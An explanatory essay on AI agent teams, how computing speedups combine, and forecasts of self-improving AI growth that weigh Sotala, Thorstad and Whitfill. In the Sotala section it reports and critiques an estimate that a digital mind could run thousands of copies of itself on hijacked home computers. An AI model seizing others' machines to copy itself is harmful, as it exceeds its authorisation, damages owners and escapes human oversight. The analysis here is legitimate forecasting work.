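Teams did well at financial analysis, which they could divide into separate questions. In planning, every kind of team did worse than one agent. When several agents split a chain of dependent decisions, each has only part of the reasoning, and they use some of the computing budget explaining it to one another. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that needed many tools, and on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. When one agent already does well, a team has less room to improve on it but still has to use computing for coordination.

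The experiment tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents is better than giving it all to one. A company with idle chips might instead give every agent the full amount. That would use more computing in total, but the company could still gain from using teams on some of the tasks where they did worse here.

Coordination problems are clearest when each agent has only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared teams of 2 to 100 agents with a single agent on tasks at three levels of difficulty. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate. With 50 agents, the loss on the two harder levels was 80% to 100%. Yet the single agent's success rate was only about 15 percentage points lower on the hardest tasks than on the easiest. The large teams gathered some of the information they needed but couldn't put it together correctly. On the easiest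 tasks, even teams of 100 succeeded more than 40% of the time.

These results probably exaggerate the drawbacks of teams in ordinary use, because a company wouldn't normally split up information that one agent could handle. They are more relevant to jobs with more information than one agent can read.

Software development falls between these extremes because programmers can write some parts of a program separately, but the parts have to fit together. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents at first made each one more efficient, but coordination then took up more and more of their effort and returns diminished. Brooks described the same pattern for human programmers.

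A scheduler can avoid some of the loss by choosing when to use a team. *SquidAgent* (2026) presents a program that orders subtasks by their dependencies and estimates at each stage whether the savings from working in parallel would outweigh the extra work. Parallel agents may each have to read the same files, and may make incompatible choices that someone has to reconcile later. SquidAgent reduces this extra work by passing on what earlier agents learned and by settling shared conventions before the work starts. If it estimates that a single agent would still be better, it runs the subtasks one after another.

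On nine tasks, SquidAgent's average throughput was 2.2 times that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and twice that of the best competing team, with work of similar quality. Its estimates count only the tokens agents read and write, so they leave out the time agents spend waiting for tools. An agent that waits ten minutes for a program's tests uses almost no tokens, but it can delay every subtask that depends on the result.

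## How the gains combine

Compression, better algorithms and parallel processors can each make a computer many times more effective, but multiplying their factors together usually overstates the combined speedup. Compressing a job's data threefold and finding an algorithm that is 100 times better usually makes the job run far less than 300 times faster, because the two changes shorten different parts of the job.

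### When gains multiply

Two gains multiply if each speeds up the whole calculation and neither changes how much the other helps. If a processor does twice as many operations per second and a new algorithm needs half as many operations, the calculation runs four times as fast. If the calculation is only part of a job, the gains multiply within that part but don't speed up the rest.

Suppose a job takes 60 seconds to transfer data, 30 to compute and 10 for everything else, such as starting programs and saving results.

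| Change | Transfer (s) | Computing (s) | Rest (s) | Total (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Data compressed 3 times | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Algorithm 100 times better | 60 | 0.3 | 10 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Both | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | 30.3 | 3.3 |

The combined speedup is 3.3, nowhere near 300. But it is larger than the product of the two separate speedups, which is 2.4. Compression shortens the transfer, so computing goes from 30% of the total time to half of it, and a better algorithm is then worth more. In general, if part i takes a share fᵢ of the original time and becomes gᵢ times as fast,

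speedup = 1 ÷ Σ (fᵢ/gᵢ)

Amdahl's law is the special case in which one part stays the same and the rest speeds up by the number of processors.

With both changes in place, the transfer takes two thirds of the remaining time. Making the algorithm another 100 times faster would save only 1%, while halving the size of the data again would make the job 1.5 times as fast. Even if transfer and computing took no time at all, the other 10 seconds would limit the speedup to a factor of 10.

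The result changes if the computer can analyse the first data while the rest are still arriving. If all three stages overlap completely, the slowest one sets the total time, which is 60 seconds before either improvement. The better algorithm alone then saves no time. Compression alone cuts the total to 30 seconds, because computing becomes the slowest stage. Adding the better algorithm cuts it to 20.

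### Matrix multiplication, step by step

Gains multiply best in a program that does only one thing. Leiserson and colleagues used matrix multiplication to show how much speed programmers can gain from software, and Schardl gives a full set of timings for it. The exercise starts with a Python program of three nested loops, whose full code is in FastCode's *mxm demo*. The table gives the timings from that program through to the fastest version.

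| Version | Kind of change | Time (s) | Gain over previous version | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | Language | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | Language | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops reordered | Memory order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisations on | Processor instructions | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Loops shared among 18 cores | Parallelism | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
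| Tables split repeatedly into blocks | Memory order | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | Processor instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions, written by hand | Processor instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Reordering the loops helped because memory holds each table row by row and the processor fetches it in contiguous blocks, according to the slides from UC Riverside. The original inner loop read down a column of the second table, so each number it needed was 4,096 places from the last, and most of each block went unused. Splitting the tables into smaller ones keeps the numbers in fast memory until the processor has finished with them. A vector instruction applies the same operation to several numbers at once.

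Changes of programming language contributed a factor of 18, memory order 15, parallelism 18 and processor instructions 11, all without changing the number of arithmetic operations. These factors multiply to about 53,000 because every change acted on the same calculation, which was almost the entire job.

Each factor in such a table is measured after the previous step, so the factors would multiply to the total even if the steps interfered with one another. A different order could give different factors. Python Programming Learning Circle's *Beyond Moore's Law* reports that the run in Leiserson's paper took about seven hours in Python and 0.41 seconds after the last step, a speedup of about 60,000. That total is within about 15% of Schardl's, but C was 47 times as fast as Python in Leiserson's run and 18 times as fast in Schardl's, so the total is more reliable than the factor for any single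 step.

Software and hardware gains also depended on each other. Schardl repeated some of the tests on a newer machine with 48 cores and 5.5 times the peak speed. The version that split the tables into blocks but used no vector instructions ran only 1.2 times as fast as before, taking 1.09 seconds instead of 1.30. The fastest version ran more than 3 times as fast, taking about 0.12 seconds instead of 0.39. A program written by hand for the new chips' wider vector instructions took 0.052 seconds.

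Leiserson told CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, that most applications won't see a gain like this. The Python program ran at less than a thousandth of 1% of the first machine's peak speed, so it could be made more than 100,000 times faster. The final version reached 42% of peak, so it could run at most 2.4 times faster on that machine unless it did less arithmetic. A programmer who had started with the optimised C program on one core would have made it 140 times faster.

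### Improvements that overlap

Innovations in AI training all reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, but Gundlach and colleagues found that their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The gains measured one at a time, including the gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers, multiplied to 21.7, but a small modern model needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM.

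Almost all of the shortfall came from four changes to the Transformer since 2017. Based on separate measurements, these changes should have given a combined 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four at once showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Dividing the predicted and measured totals by these figures leaves a factor of about 6 in both cases for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. An engineer who compared the old and new engines this way would overestimate how much the modern engine contributes, and would make the same mistake with every other part.

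Suppose training takes 100 units of compute with an old design and 50 with a modern one that updates two components, but still takes 100 if only one of them is updated. Removing either component from the modern design doubles the compute needed, so each appears to give a twofold gain, and multiplying the two suggests a fourfold gain. The actual combined gain is twofold. Adding each component separately to the old design would show no gain from either. Testing components one at a time can therefore overstate or understate their combined gain, depending on which design the researcher starts from.

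The size of the effect is uncertain. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives 5.9 for the whole change and 2.7 for the four changes since 2017. The 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55, but the 5.9 is even further below 21.7. The tests also used very small models. Still, the results are a good reason not to multiply gains from separate papers. Multiplying the gains from twenty papers that each report a 20% improvement would give a 38-fold gain, but only a test of all twenty together could confirm it.

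### Gains that conflict

Some improvements use a resource that another improvement needs. If compressing and decompressing the data in the 100-second job took 15 seconds of processor time, compression would cut the total to 75 seconds instead of 60. On a link ten times as fast, compression would save only 4 seconds of transfer, so it would make the job slower.

The best algorithm for one processor may also be a poor choice for many. Suppose algorithm A takes 1,000 seconds on one processor and divides perfectly, while algorithm B takes 100 seconds but half of its work must run in sequence. On 100 processors, A takes 10 seconds and B takes 50.5. A is faster on any number of processors above 19. A programmer who multiplied B's tenfold advantage on one processor by A's hundredfold speedup would expect the job to take 1 second, but neither algorithm can run that fast on 100 processors.

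Schardl reports a real case of this kind. On 48 cores, the hand-written program took 0.052 seconds and Intel's library took 0.061. On 24 cores, the library was faster, taking 0.082 seconds while the hand-written program took 0.092.

Conflicts can arise inside a single core too. Schardl tried rearranging numbers within the processor so that the program could fetch them from memory half as often, but this version was slower than before, at 0.063 seconds. One unit of the chip had to do all the rearranging as well as some of the arithmetic, and it couldn't keep up. Wider vector instructions had a similar drawback, because many Intel chips lower their clock speed while executing them, which slows down everything else the core is doing.

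Other combinations are worth more together than separately. Covenant-72B's developers trained it on distant machines over the internet, and compressing the updates by a factor of 146 helped make this practical. The compression would have been of little use if all their chips had been in one building with fast links.

### More computing and more ability

If several gains multiply to let a computer do 1,000 times as much work, it can solve 1,000 times as many problems of the same kind, but it won't necessarily be 1,000 times as good at solving hard ones. If a chess program gains 60 Elo points from each doubling of speed, a thousandfold increase adds about 600 points, which gives it an expected score of 97% against the same program at its original speed. Another 600 points would require another thousandfold increase.

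In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that this pattern is general. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that it would be implausible to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

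The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, but whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo ratings are logarithmic. On the figures above, making a chess program four times as fast adds 120 points, which doubles the ratio of its expected score to its opponent's. The ratio therefore grows with the square root of computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the ratio also grows exponentially, at half the rate.

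Thorstad challenged believers in explosive growth to name a plausible measure of performance that shows a consistent exponential increase. METR has since published one, called the time horizon. It is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. According to Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

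Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, and estimate that better methods made that compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grew more than 11-fold a year, and the time horizon rose roughly with its square root. Thorstad seems right that performance grows more slowly than the resources behind it, but on this measure it has still grown exponentially. One could object that a model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as intelligent, and nobody has a unit of intelligence to settle this.

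### Sotala's case for large gains

Forecasters have used the history of computing to argue both that AI could improve enormously and that its growth will meet limits. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), an early example of the first argument, lists ways a digital mind could surpass people, including faster hardware, better algorithms and the ability to copy itself. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer, either as a copy of a human brain or as an AI built from scratch. A mind that thought only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month of thinking time each year.

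Sotala cites the 43-million-fold speedup in a production-planning problem, of which a factor of 43,000 came from software. Sotala then applies Amdahl's law to parallel hardware and concludes that a computer several orders of magnitude more powerful might think only modestly faster. Following Gustafson, Sotala suggests that the extra processors could instead let a mind pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. Brain size correlates with intelligence within and across species, which Sotala takes as a sign that parallel power makes minds more capable. This is weak evidence about adding processors to a finished program, since larger brains may differ in other ways.

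The planning problem is a poor guide to what a digital mind could gain, because it improved far more than the average linear program, let alone the typical algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey. The speedup also applies to only one kind of task. If a mind spent 30% of its time on such planning, making the planning 43,000 times faster would make the whole mind only 1.4 times as fast.

The software that matters most to an AI, such as matrix multiplication, may also have little room left for improvement, because programmers have already tuned it heavily for AI chips. AlphaEvolve's improvement to matrix multiplication cut Google's total training time by only 1%. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from software and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

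Sotala's broader claim has held up better than the example. Training methods had much more room for improvement than matrix multiplication, and they became hundreds or thousands of times more efficient at large scales in about a decade. Developers achieved this by changing how models learn, which is closer than a faster solver to what Sotala meant by a mind improving its own algorithms.

The estimate of how many copies a mind could make is more sensitive to its assumptions. Sotala calculates that a mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked home computers, assuming that each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP per second and that home computers become 100 times as powerful. But Sotala also quotes estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second for a copied human brain. Even at the low end of that range, the same computers couldn't run one copy. The copies would also be connected by slow links, so they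 would be most useful for jobs that rarely required them to communicate.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad challenges the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers the claim extraordinary and doubts that its defenders have enough evidence for the growth it requires.

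The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. Let I stand for the system's intelligence, and suppose that effort grows in proportion to I because the system does its own research. The outcome then depends on what happens to difficulty:

- If difficulty grows in proportion to I, progress is linear.
- If difficulty stays constant, the rate of progress is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
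- If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and the model reaches infinity in a finite time.

In the version of Bostrom's model that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model assumes that improving intelligence gets easier, which Bostrom supported by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI research to become harder in the same way, whoever does it, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

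This is a good argument against falling difficulty, but a weaker argument against rapid growth. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year. A company that can run copies of an AI researcher could increase its research effort much faster than that, if the copies can do the work. AI has also found ideas that people had missed, including the theoretical advances of late 2026 on Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication, though those advances didn't make programs faster in practice.

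Thorstad next objects that if nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up and the rest cannot, this bottleneck limits the whole algorithm to a tenfold speedup. That is true if the remaining tenth of the components takes a tenth of the running time. If it took only 1%, the limit would be a hundredfold. Apparent bottlenecks can also shrink when people work on them, as happened with the "housekeeping" that Amdahl expected to hold back parallel computers. And a tenfold speedup of AI research would be enormous, fitting ten years of progress into one. The objection is strongest against the thousandfold and larger gains that Thorstad set out to criticise, because almost every part of the research process would have to speed up by that much.

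Physical limits are a further obstacle, because energy, materials and factories take time to supply, and Thorstad notes that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Fast growth can also end before it reaches anything dramatic. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

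The strongest evidence against Thorstad is that AI progress has recently sped up, and its pace has about doubled at Anthropic if METR is right. METR tentatively attributes most of the speedup to AI assistance, the kind of feedback Thorstad doubted would last. However, one doubling could be either the start of an explosion or a burst of easy gains from a new tool.

### Whitfill's case for compute as the limit

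Thorstad names several possible limits on growth. Whitfill and colleagues build a model around one of them, the compute that researchers use for experiments. Let A be the efficiency of training methods, C the training compute and E the experimental compute. The time horizon depends on A × C, and methods improve according to

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

The constant β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments help. Methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the long run, the growth rate of A is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs.

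OpenAI's 2025 projections implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues fed these projections into the model and forecast that AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The slowdown delayed 80% reliability by seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The language models within each family differ in size but were trained by nearly the same method. As their model predicts, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with similar slopes for both families. The lines flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers suggest this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between model size and data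 varied. Correcting for this improved the fit.

This test covers only what happens when a developer trains a larger model with a fixed method, not the more controversial assumption that compute is the only input that limits research. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and acknowledge that it rules out in advance any runaway growth driven by software alone.

An appendix adds researchers' labour as a second input. Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, λ/β is 1, and both inputs have been growing at the same rate. If both growth rates halve, the time horizon grows half as fast. If compute growth halves but AI researchers make labour grow twice as fast as before, the time horizon's growth rate falls by only an eighth. This version assumes that extra labour can make up for missing experiments. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, additional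 researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for treating progress as dependent on compute, though for a different reason. They estimate that the largest efficiency gains come only in large training runs, so they criticise forecasts that assume smooth exponential gains regardless of the amount of compute.

METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against Whitfill's model, in which growth speeds up only if compute does. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the company's acceleration. The model could still be right if Anthropic's experimental compute grew unusually fast. The data Whitfill and colleagues used can't settle the question, because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so nobody could observe what happens to one when the other slows.
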